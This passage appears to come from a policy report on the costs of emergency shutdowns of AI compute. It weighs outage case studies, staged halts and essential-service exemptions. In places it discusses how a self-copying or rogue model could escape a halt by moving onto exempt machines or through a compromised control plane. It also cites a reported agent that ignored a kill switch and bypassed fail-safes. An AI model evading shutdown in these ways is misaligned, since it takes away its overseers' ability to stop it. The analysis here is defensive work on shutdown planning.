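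European authorities have become more concerned since then. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a study in the same review, which found that firms using AI for different purposes could still share a risk. One bank might lose its credit scoring and another its fraud detection because both relied on the same provider.

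About a third of the cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 originated with outside suppliers, according to ECB figures in Income Magazine's *BCE: Externalizarea este un risc mai mare pentru băncile din zona euro*. These were not specifically AI failures. The ECB also wants banks to advise customers to keep enough cash, which they can use without computers, in case their bank is affected.

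Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers on 31 August 2026. He warned that dependence on a handful of technology companies could weaken confidence in markets, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* adds that he urged firms to prepare to lose shared technology at the same time as others. His main concern was cyberattacks, but firms would need much the same preparations for an ordered halt.

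### Weather forecasting and biology

Weather agencies now use AI forecasts routinely. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its AI system, AIFS, into operation in February 2025, and the American weather agency, NOAA, followed with its own AI models in December. These models learn from decades of past weather instead of calculating the physics of the atmosphere, and once trained they need little hardware. Lang and colleagues (2024) reported that AIFS could produce a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one A100 GPU.

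If AIFS stopped, Europe would still have forecasts from ECMWF's conventional model, which runs alongside it on ordinary processors. Forecasters would lose some accuracy when the next AI forecast failed to arrive a few hours later. AIFS itself depends on the conventional model, because ECMWF uses that model to combine the latest observations into the picture of the current atmosphere from which AIFS starts.

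A halt could do more damage in Switzerland. The national weather service, MeteoSwiss, runs its conventional forecasts on GPUs in a supercomputer called Alps. Researchers have also used Alps to train Apertus, a large language model. Cutting the power to the whole machine to stop an AI training run could interrupt the country's detailed forecasts, unless a backup computer took over. Forecasters could use ECMWF's global forecasts instead, but their grid points are about nine kilometres apart, compared with one kilometre in MeteoSwiss's finest model. The global grid might be too coarse to predict a storm in a particular valley.

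Biologists can usually wait longer. Many use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its public database contains more than 200 million predictions, which researchers could still consult without accelerators if the ordinary servers holding it kept running. They would have to postpone new predictions. A halt of a few days would rarely hurt anyone, but one of several weeks could delay drug research.

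Some biological computing is urgent, however. Gorzynski and colleagues (2022) sequenced the genomes of 12 seriously ill patients to look for genetic diseases. As the sequencing machines ran, the team sent their data to GPUs in Google's cloud. Its fastest diagnosis took 7 hours and 18 minutes. Halting the GPUs during this work could have delayed treatment by hours or more. The sequencers would have kept producing data, but the team would have needed other GPUs, or much more time on ordinary processors, to interpret it.

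This case also complicates NVIDIA's list, because a DNA sequencer may contain a GPU and still rely on others in a distant data centre. A data-centre halt could therefore affect a sequencer in one hospital but not the same model in another.

### Software and agents built on a few models

Many companies sell software that relies partly on another company's AI model. A legal research tool or a programming assistant may send each question to OpenAI or Anthropic and display the answer. If the model stops, that part of the product fails within seconds, even though the seller's own servers still work. Customers may not know which model the product uses.

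The harm from a halt depends on the work it interrupts. A programmer can write code by hand for a day, but a company that lets AI agents process all its orders may be unable to trade within hours. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that losing a model could disrupt such work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks small companies are at greater risk because they can less easily afford several models. Both work for companies that sell security products, and neither gives figures for how many customers could keep working.

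They advise listing every process that depends on a model, finding an alternative for the important ones and not relying on one provider. That would help if a single model stopped, but during a broad halt all the halted company's customers would look for a replacement at the same time.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of the shortage. Suppose all five developers used half their compute to serve customers at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's service stopped, its customers would need about 870,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere. The other four developers would have about 2.2 million serving their own customers, so they could take on all of OpenAI's customers only if about 40% of that capacity was idle or if they moved chips from research. Substantial idle capacity seems unlikely, because in May 2026 Epoch AI described supply as tight and reported that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30%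 that year.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its Azure cloud customers on hardware that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI estimates that this hardware could add about 25% to OpenAI's total compute, with 50% as an upper limit. Azure customers might therefore keep access to the models if a hardware or control-plane problem took down OpenAI's own fleet, but if the model itself was dangerous, someone would have to stop the Azure copies too.

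A company can also keep a smaller model on its own computers. The FSB notes that firms can download open-weight models and run them without a cloud provider. A small one may need very little hardware. It might sort customers' emails well enough but do poorly at complex programming, so a company would have to test it before the emergency.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are among the few transport systems that already depend on advanced AI every day. Waymo's cars carry their main driving computer on board, so they would not lose control if a data centre stopped. But passengers could have trouble ordering a ride, and cars that needed help from remote staff might get stuck if the halt also disabled the software connecting them. An off switch inside the car's own chips would be far more dangerous, and the car would need a separate backup system to stop safely.

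### Dependence and fallbacks compared

The times in the table are estimates of how soon harm could begin if the computing stopped without warning. Except for the 11 minutes in the stroke trial, they are based on how people use each system, not on measurements of a halt.

| Use | Where the computation usually happens | What stops | How soon harm could follow | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT or MRI scanning | In or beside the scanner | Nothing in a data-centre halt; scanning if the scanner's own GPU is disabled | At once for an urgent patient | Another scanner or hospital |
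| Stroke alerts | Cloud or hospital server | Automatic alerts to specialists | With the next stroke patient, whose treatment might start about 11 minutes later | A radiologist reads the scan and telephones |
| Mammogram reading | Cloud or hospital server | AI support for radiologists | Days to weeks, as a backlog grows | Two radiologists read each mammogram |
| Predictions of patients' risk | Records system, often on ordinary processors | Often nothing | Hours, if the model needs accelerators | Examinations and simpler warning scores |
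| Doctors' notes | Supplier's cloud | Draft notes | The same day, mainly as extra work | Doctors type the notes |
| Fraud detection | Bank's or card network's own computers, sometimes a supplier's | Risk scores that need accelerators | Minutes | Fixed rules and checks by staff |
| Fast trading | Firm's own computers near the exchange | Usually nothing in a cloud halt | Seconds to minutes, if the firm's own chips stop | Cancel orders and stop trading |
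| Bank chatbots | AI company's service or cloud | Automated answers | Hours, as queues grow | Staff and the ordinary website |
| ECMWF's AI forecasts | Weather centre's own or dedicated computers | The next AI forecast | Hours | Conventional forecast |
| MeteoSwiss's conventional forecasts | GPUs in a shared supercomputer | Detailed local forecasts | Hours, sooner in a storm | Backup computer or coarser global forecasts |
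| Protein prediction | University cluster or cloud | New predictions | Usually weeks | Existing database, or waiting |
| Urgent genome analysis | Sometimes rented GPUs | Interpretation of the sequence | Hours | Other GPUs or slower processing |
| Software and agents built on language models | AI company's service or cloud | Any function that needs the model | Minutes to days, depending on the task | Another provider, a local model or staff |
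| Recommender systems | Technology company's data centres | Personalised posts and advertisements | Lost income within minutes, but little danger | Simpler ranking |
| Driverless taxis | In the car, with some services in data centres | Mainly bookings and some remote help in a data-centre halt | Minutes, if a car is stuck | Onboard driving system and staff on the road |

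## What past shutdowns and outages cost

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone from 12 June to 1 July. This is the closest precedent for an ordered halt of a major AI service, although it stopped only two models and left the chips running. Ordinary computing outages are less similar to an accelerator halt, but analysts have measured what some of them cost.

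### An order about some users that stopped all of them

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The US government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

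| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order, which takes effect at once, and disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access and makes Fable 5 available worldwide on its own services |

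Anthropic suspended the models within about three and a half hours of receiving the letter, if the time on its status notice, 12:50 am on 13 June, is in UTC. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the notice. Cloud providers also sold access to the models, so Anthropic needed their help. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

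The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To comply exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind every request, but it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. A customer's key doesn't establish nationality either, because an American company may use one key for employees from many countries and for software that passes on requests from the public.

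The order also made serving even one foreign national a much more serious error than cutting off every American, because only the first would have breached it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) concluded that the directive's scope made selective compliance impractical. Anthropic cut off everyone in the group named in the order, but all its American users also lost access to both models.

The partial restoration on 26 June relied on Anthropic being able to identify the users who were allowed access. The government approved particular American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Their employees could use Mythos 5 even if they were not US nationals, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it too. More than 100 institutions regained access, the Washington Examiner reports in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after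 block*. About 200 firms had been using Mythos before the order, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

Access now depended on a user's organisation, which Anthropic could check, rather than nationality. If the original order had named organisations or accounts, Anthropic could probably have complied without disabling the models for everyone else. An order to halt one workload on accelerators could stop others for the same reason. An operator told to stop "the rogue agent" can avoid halting other work only if its control plane has a record, such as a job number or an account, that identifies the agent.

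### What customers lost and what they used instead

Customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but could keep using Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, its most capable model still on general sale. The accelerators could therefore go on serving the same people. There appears to be no public estimate of the suspension's total cost. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the research firm Gartner judged the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Anthropic described the model as already deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few could have come to depend on it so soon.

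Developers who had been testing Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's earlier Opus models. The Next Web considered this a significant downgrade for programming-heavy work. Cosmic, a software company that builds on Claude, describes agents and automated workflows that switched to Opus 4.8 during the suspension in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. When Cosmic re-enabled Fable 5 on 1 July, those agents stayed on the older model until their owners moved them back.

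Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers gained similar tools. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. In their letter, they argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Delays to security work matter, but nobody has shown how many flaws went unfixed because of the ban.

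The effect on Anthropic's business is also uncertain. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examines traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It measures traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The table shows its weekly figures and Anthropic's volume, which is calculated from them.

| Week in June | Total traffic, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume, trillion tokens | GLM's share |
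|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* attributes most of Anthropic's lost share to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Z.ai announced a new version, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at one-tenth of Fable 5's price, so some customers would presumably have tried it even without the suspension. Anthropic also handled about a trillion more tokens in the last week of the table than in the first, before Fable 5 existed. The suspension may have slowed Anthropic's growth, but these figures do not show customers leaving in large numbers. Developers on OpenRouter can change models unusually easily, so they are a poor guide to what a hospital or bank would do.

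Customers who had switched to another Anthropic model could have lost service a second time, because several of the company's remaining models had errors on 23 June, during the suspension. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) lists Claude.ai and the programming interface among the affected services.

Some disruption continued after 1 July. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The suspension's safety benefit is disputed. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If those tests are representative, the suspension kept little from attackers that they could not find elsewhere.

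### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The update supplied 21 input fields where the software expected 20, according to Actuarial Review, and the computers crashed. Technicians could not send the repair over the internet, so they had to work on each computer directly, which took hours at some organisations and days at others.

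In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%, on 19 July. They used a system they already had for detecting ransomware attacks, which checked whether hospitals' computers responded over the internet. It scanned address ranges every three hours and connections to patient records every two and a half hours, so they could compare that day with the two weeks before.

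The researchers then classified 1,098 failed services by purpose. They judged 239, or 22%, to be directly involved in patient care, including systems for viewing scans, reading patients' records and monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. More than half had no clear connection with patients or were services they could not identify. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

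These figures measure technology outages, not injuries. The researchers observed hospitals from outside, so they could not see whether a doctor who was unable to open a scan on one computer found another that worked. They also could not see a failure inside a hospital if its internet services still responded. The study covered only hospitals that used Epic's records software.

Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, estimated American losses at more than $5 billion. It estimated that $540 million to $1.08 billion of this was insured, at most about a fifth of the total, according to an Artemis report cited in Actuarial Review. Many companies had no suitable insurance, and many policies pay only after a waiting period.

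The $5 billion figure could be a misleading estimate of what an accelerator halt would cost, because the failure disabled the ordinary computers that staff used for most of their work. The case is more useful as a warning about embedded off-switches, which would be in every new chip, much as Falcon ran on every protected computer. One faulty update could stop chips belonging to thousands of customers, and if the repair needed hands-on access, the chips would stay off much longer than intended.

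### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

A fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on the night of 19 October 2025 took less than three hours to repair but disrupted customers for more than 14. It began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the cause was a flaw in the automation that maintains the database's entry in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses.

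Several copies of a program kept that entry up to date. One copy fell behind and overwrote a newer list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list and left the entry empty. Every system that looked up the database then failed to connect. Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and had restored the entry by 2:25 am Pacific time, two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

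Restarting the services that depended on the database took much longer. AWS's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. While the database was down, the leases began to expire. Running virtual machines were unharmed, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When the database returned, the software tried to renew so many leases that some attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they restored the leases by 5:28 am by limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the management software. A backlog of network settings delayed new machines until 10:36 am, and AWS kept some limits in place until 1:50 pm.

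Operating licences for chips could create a similar queue after a broad halt. In Petrie's design, every chip would need new licences after a power cut. If each of the 10,000 security blocks on a chip needed its own licence, restarting 100,000 chips would take a billion signatures. A delay would also be worse than it was at AWS, because an expired operating licence stops existing work, while AWS's expired leases left it running.

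Some of the damage spread beyond Virginia. For a time, customers worldwide could not sign in to Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, with certain credentials, because the software checked them in Virginia. Customers also could not open support requests for almost three hours. An operator planning to halt one site would need to know about such hidden dependencies beforehand, since a job in another country might rely on that site.

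Parametrix estimated that the AWS outage cost American companies $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). Parametrix based the estimate on continuous tests of data centres and online services. These tests show which services failed and for how long, but converting downtime into money also requires assumptions about how much business each customer lost. A week earlier, Parametrix had told Artemis that the outage may have cost technology and internet services billions worldwide. The two figures cover different areas and perhaps different kinds of loss.

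CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, made a preliminary estimate of $38 million to $581 million in insured losses, most likely near the lower end. It also counted about 70,000 affected organisations, according to Actuarial Review.

### The fire at South Korea's government data centre

In September 2025 officials in South Korea deliberately shut down hundreds of working computer systems during a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon. The centre belonged to the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs systems for ministries and local governments. Contractors were moving old lithium-ion batteries from the server floor to the basement when a battery pack in the basement caught fire, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025).

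The fire directly damaged 96 systems. Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway* reports that staff shut down another 551 as a precaution. They stopped nearly six undamaged systems for each damaged one. Among the recent outages, this is the clearest example of people choosing a broad halt to contain a danger, although the danger was a fire and the systems were ordinary government computer systems.

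By 9 October, 13 days after the fire began, the government had restored only about 193 of the 709 systems (27.2%), according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. Even if all 193 were among the 551 that staff had shut down as a precaution, about 358 of those would still have been off. An undamaged system may have to wait for power, cooling, network equipment or another system it exchanges data with.

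The government restored its most important systems faster than the rest, but nine of the 40 in the highest grade were still down after 21 days. Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored* gives a recovery rate of 77.5% for that grade at that point, compared with 50.4% overall. The last systems returned on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*.

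Poor preparation made the outage longer. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 4.3% of the centre's servers had disaster recovery, in which a second server takes over immediately. Other systems had copies of their data but no standby machine to use them on. According to BEST Magazine, officials also lost 858 terabytes of files on a shared drive that had no backup. There appears to be no public estimate of the total cost.

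A halt of accelerators would not burn the hardware, so most of it should return sooner than 95 days. The slow return of undamaged systems is more relevant to such a halt. Cutting the power to a building full of AI hardware might stop every job in seconds, but the hospital's work might not restart when the danger passed.

### Cloud regions lost to drone strikes

In early March 2026, drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged infrastructure near a third data centre, in Bahrain. Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage. Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again on 23 March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

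AWS divides each region into zones, separate groups of data centres that can replace one another if one fails. The strikes left two of the three zones in the Emirates badly impaired. According to an AWS statement quoted in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, the third kept operating, but some of its services depended on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that ordinary backup plans failed because two zones were lost together. Customers were responsible for arranging copies in more distant regions, and some had not done so.

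On 30 April, about two months later, AWS still could not support customers' applications in either region. It had suspended billing there and expected several more months of work, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). No one appears to have published a total for the customers' losses.

The failure of the backup plans is more relevant to an emergency halt than the long repair time, which matters little if the halt leaves buildings intact. Customers usually prepare for one site or zone to fail at a time, but an order covering all of an operator's accelerators would stop the main service and its nearby backups together.

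### How losses grow with duration

A short incident on 21 July 2026 caused errors in Fable 5 across Anthropic's website, programming interface and other products. *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) shows 48 minutes between the first notice and the final one, with a fix in place after 28. It includes no cost estimate. Most users could probably try again later, but the interruption may have caused more trouble for people whose agents were halfway through a task.

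Cyberattacks on hospitals provide some evidence of what longer outages cost. According to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack led Britain's National Health Service to cancel almost 20,000 appointments and cost £92 million over four days. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a cyberattack forces a hospital to work without its normal systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million. That is roughly $400,000 a day per hospital.

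The table separates total losses, insured losses and effects on patients. A blank cell means there appears to be no public figure, not that the loss was zero.

| Case | Duration | Total loss | Insured loss | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 errors, July 2026 | 48 minutes | – | – | – |
| AWS, October 2025 | About 14.5 hours | $500–650 million for US companies | $38–581 million | – |
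| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Hours for most hospital services, days for some | Over $5 billion in the US | $540 million–1.08 billion | 239 patient-care services disrupted |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Four days | £92 million for the health service | – | Almost 20,000 appointments cancelled |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | Between 18 and 19 days | – | – | – |
| South Korean fire, 2025 | Up to 95 days | – | – | – |
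| AWS in the Gulf, 2026 | Two months by the end of April, with months more expected | – | – | – |

The costs in these cases depended on how many people relied on the affected computers, as well as on how long the outage lasted. The CrowdStrike failure cost American companies at least seven or eight times as much as the AWS outage, although most of the hospital services in Tully and colleagues' study recovered in less time than AWS did. The CrowdStrike update disabled machines that people were using, whereas existing virtual machines at AWS kept running and the worst disruption happened while most Americans were asleep.

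The cost of a single outage, however, depends heavily on how long it lasts, because some customers lose money immediately while others can postpone their work or find a substitute. Suppose three companies each lose $10,000 an hour once the loss of an AI service starts to affect them. The first is affected at once and has no substitute. The second can postpone its work for eight hours. The third is affected at once but switches to a poorer model after 24 hours, which reduces its loss to $1,000 an hour.

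| Duration of halt | No substitute | Can wait eight hours | Finds a substitute after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 10 hours | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 days | $2,400,000 | $2,320,000 | $456,000 |

Being able to wait saves the second company 80% of the loss in a ten-hour halt, but only about 3% in a ten-day one. A substitute makes no difference in the shorter halt and saves 81% in the longer one. Harm to patients could rise more sharply with the length of a halt than business losses do. A radiology department might clear one missed day of scans over the following week, but after ten missed days some patients' diseases could have progressed.

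Insurance figures distort this pattern. Actuarial Review notes that policies covering a supplier's failure often have payout limits and waiting periods of eight hours or more. If the company with no substitute had a policy that paid only for losses after the eighth hour, it would recover nothing for the 30-minute halt, $20,000 (20% of its loss) for the ten-hour one and $2.32 million (97%) for the ten-day one, assuming it stayed within the limit. Low insured losses from a short outage therefore do not show that the outage did little harm, and they may greatly understate what insurers would face in a long halt.

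Parametrix sells policies that pay according to the measured length of an outage, after a waiting period that is typically three hours or longer for AWS's Virginia region. It measured the first phase of the October outage at two hours and 36 minutes. Insurance Edge reports that Parametrix decided to add the second phase, which lasted seven and a half hours, when determining which policyholders had met the waiting period. A halt that started and stopped repeatedly would also raise the question of whether to add its phases together.

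### How far these losses apply to accelerators

None of the cases was a deliberate halt of accelerators. Most involved ordinary servers, which do work that almost every online service needs, such as storing records and checking passwords. If an operator stopped only its accelerators, those functions could continue. Halting accelerators would therefore probably cause less immediate disruption than losing the same number of ordinary servers.

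Substitutes could be harder to find in an AI halt, though. During the AWS outage, customers with database copies in other regions could still use them. CrowdStrike's customers could use their own computers again once technicians had repaired them. A fleet-wide halt would stop all of an AI company's models at once, and its customers would need accelerators that other people were already using. The Fable 5 suspension was much milder in this respect, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8 from the same supplier within minutes.

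The harm from a suspension also depends on how long the service has been available. Gartner judged that the suspension did limited harm, but the model was only three days old. A company that had spent a year building its work around one model, and had moved its experienced staff to other jobs, would be harmed more. Gartner advised firms to separate work that another model could do from work that people would have to take back.

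Estimates for a much larger failure are very rough, even for ordinary computing. In 2017 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that an extreme cloud interruption would cost $15 billion to $121 billion worldwide, according to Actuarial Review. That estimate predates today's AI services, and applying it to an accelerator fleet would require guessing how much of the loss came from AI and how many customers could manage without it.

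An ordered halt also differs from an accident in what determines its length. AWS's engineers worked to restore service from the first minutes. Anthropic could have served Fable 5 throughout the suspension, but it had to wait while it developed a new safeguard and negotiated with the government. It restored the model the day after the government lifted the controls.

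## Halting in stages and exempting essential services

An operator can plan for a halt by deciding what to stop first, what to leave running and what to restart first. A staged halt begins with the narrowest or least disruptive stop and widens only if that fails. Electricity companies have long followed such plans when they must cut off some customers to keep the grid from collapsing.

### How grid operators ration power

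Load-shedding is the deliberate disconnection of electricity customers. When supplies run short in Texas, the grid operator ERCOT first calls on reserves and asks the public to use less. It then cuts off large customers that are paid to accept interruptions. If that is not enough, it orders rotating blackouts and tells each local utility how many megawatts to cut.

A utility usually sheds load by disconnecting whole feeders, circuits that may each supply a few thousand customers. Staff keep a list of feeders that serve hospitals, water works and emergency call centres, and leave those on. They disconnect a group of other feeders, typically for 15 to 45 minutes, then restore it and disconnect the next group. An office next to a hospital keeps its power if it shares the hospital's feeder. A clinic loses power along with its neighbours if staff have left its feeder off the list.

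Rotating outages, as grid operators do, would not work for halting accelerators. Grid operators can cut any customer's demand because they only need to lower the total, but a halt has to stop particular chips and keep them stopped. If an operator with five clusters halted one at a time, a suspect workload in one of them would still run four-fifths of the time. The operator could search the clusters in turn, stopping, examining and restarting each one, but it would have to prevent the suspect workload from moving into a cluster that staff had already cleared.

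### How the exemptions failed in Texas

Early on 15 February 2021, after a winter storm froze equipment at power stations and gas wells, ERCOT ordered blackouts that peaked at 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, according to a joint report that the regulators FERC and NERC published that November.

Gas-fired power stations supplied much of the state's electricity, and many of the gas facilities that fed them ran on grid electricity. FERC and NERC found that most of the facilities they surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. When utilities cut off those facilities, less gas reached the power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage. But freezing weather did more damage than the missing exemptions. The regulators attributed about 43% of the fall in gas production to the cold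 and about 21% to power losses at gas facilities, some of which were caused by the storm rather than the ordered blackouts.

The exemptions also made it harder to spread the blackouts evenly. Austin's city utility had to keep power on for feeders that served critical customers, and the cuts were so deep that it had no other feeders left to rotate. Some homes went without power for days while empty downtown offices stayed lit because they shared circuits with critical buildings.

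A list of exempt AI services could leave out something equally important, such as a login service or database that a hospital's model needs.

### Stages for the 100,000-chip fleet

An operator can order the stages by how much each one harms bystanders. Throttling comes before stopping, because throttled customers still get a slow service. Training and research come before serving, because halting them mostly causes delays. The suspect's own cluster comes before other clusters, and essential services come last.

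In the earlier example, suppose half the uninvolved chips in each cluster do training and research, half serve customers, and 1,000 of the serving chips in each cluster run essential services. Responders know that the suspect is in the first cluster, but not which jobs belong to it or that it has another 100 chips in the second. The table shows the running total of uninvolved chips idled and the coverage in two cases, one where the suspect is a research job, like the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and one where it is a customer's agent.

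| Stage | Uninvolved chips idled so far | Coverage if the suspect is a research job | Coverage if it is a customer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Throttle the first cluster | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Stop its training and research | 9,050 | 95% | 0% |
| 3. Stop its ordinary serving | 17,100 | 95% | 95% |
| 4. Stop everything except essential services in the second cluster | 36,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 5. Do the same in the other three clusters | 93,000 | 100% | 100% |
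| 6. Stop the essential services | 98,000 | 100% | 100% |

If the suspect is a research job, stage 2 stops nearly all of it and idles half as many uninvolved chips as halting the whole first cluster. If the suspect is a customer's agent, stage 2 idles 9,050 chips with no benefit. Responders who know they are looking for a customer's agent should therefore halt serving first, even though that usually does more harm.

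Throttling would still affect uninvolved customers, despite its zero. Slowing the first cluster by 80% would take as much computing from them as idling 14,480 chips, which is more than they would lose in stage 2. A hospital service that normally uses a tenth of its capacity could keep running normally, but one that uses half would receive requests faster than it could answer them. The suspect would keep about 24% of its computing power, counting its 100 unthrottled chips in the second cluster.

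Stages 2 to 5 also rely on software that can distinguish essential jobs from the others running alongside them. If responders no longer trusted that software and cut the first cluster's power, 1,000 essential chips would stop too. The operator could avoid this by putting all 5,000 essential chips in the fifth cluster, preferably at a separate site, and moving other work into the space they leave. It could then cut power to the first and second clusters without interrupting an essential service. This arrangement would reduce flexibility in normal times, and a fire or network fault at that site could interrupt every essential service at once unless the operator kept spare capacity elsewhere.

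Each stage should use a different mechanism where possible, so that one fault does not disable them all. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before someone stopped it by hand. Practising the shutdown also matters. ITPro reports that Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, but the result suggests that many organisations could not rely on even the first stage.

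### Restarting in order

The operator can restart the fleet in roughly the reverse order. Login, storage and network services come first, because everything else depends on them. Essential services follow, then ordinary serving, then training. The suspect's cluster should not return to service until staff have rebuilt it or shown that it is clean.

The order in which servers restart can matter more than the total restart time. In the earlier example, each server loads one terabyte of model weights and the shared storage delivers one terabyte per second. With eight chips to a server, the fleet has 12,500 servers. If all of them load at once, every customer waits about three and a half hours. If the 625 servers for essential services load first, they finish in about ten minutes, and the rest still finish after about three and a half hours.

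### Exempt machines as a refuge

A model that can copy itself might move to the machines the halt spares. The 5,000 essential chips in the example would have room for the whole suspect workload, which needs 2,000. A model that only had to last until the halt ended might need just one server.

The operator can reduce this risk by sealing the exempt machines when the emergency begins, so that they accept no new jobs or software and exchange data only with named customers. The operator could also watch for missing capacity. A suspect that took 2,000 of the 5,000 chips would noticeably slow the hospitals' services, but one that took only 50, or 1%, might escape notice.

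Sealing off a service does not help if it already runs on the model suspected of causing the emergency, as a hospital's assistant might. It is safer to exempt the service but require it to switch to a different model, which the hospital would have to test beforehand.

The objection is strongest when the operator enforces the exemption through a control plane that the suspect model may have entered. A separate site with its own administrators and credentials protects patients better and is harder for a rogue model to use as a refuge. Responders still need to be able to stop the exempt machines as a last stage, because if they promised never to do so, any suspect model that reached those machines would be safe from the halt.

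### Lists that go out of date or grow too long

Texas shows the danger of not checking whether an exemption list is complete. AI services change faster than gas facilities. A hospital may change suppliers in a month, and a supplier may move its work to another cloud without telling the hospital. An operator could make each exemption expire after a year unless the customer confirms what it depends on and tests its fallback. The operator could also disconnect the non-exempt machines in a drill to check that the exempt services work without them.

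Exemptions attract lobbying because an exempt data centre could charge customers more for service that continues during a halt. Every customer has some reason to call its work essential, and a long list of exemptions leaves little to halt, as Austin found with its feeders. One remedy is to attach duties to an exemption. After the 2021 storm, Texas required gas facilities to identify themselves as critical and made many of them prepare for extreme weather. An exempt AI service might have to accept dedicated hardware, strict identity checks and regular inspections, which would deter companies that had another way to keep working.

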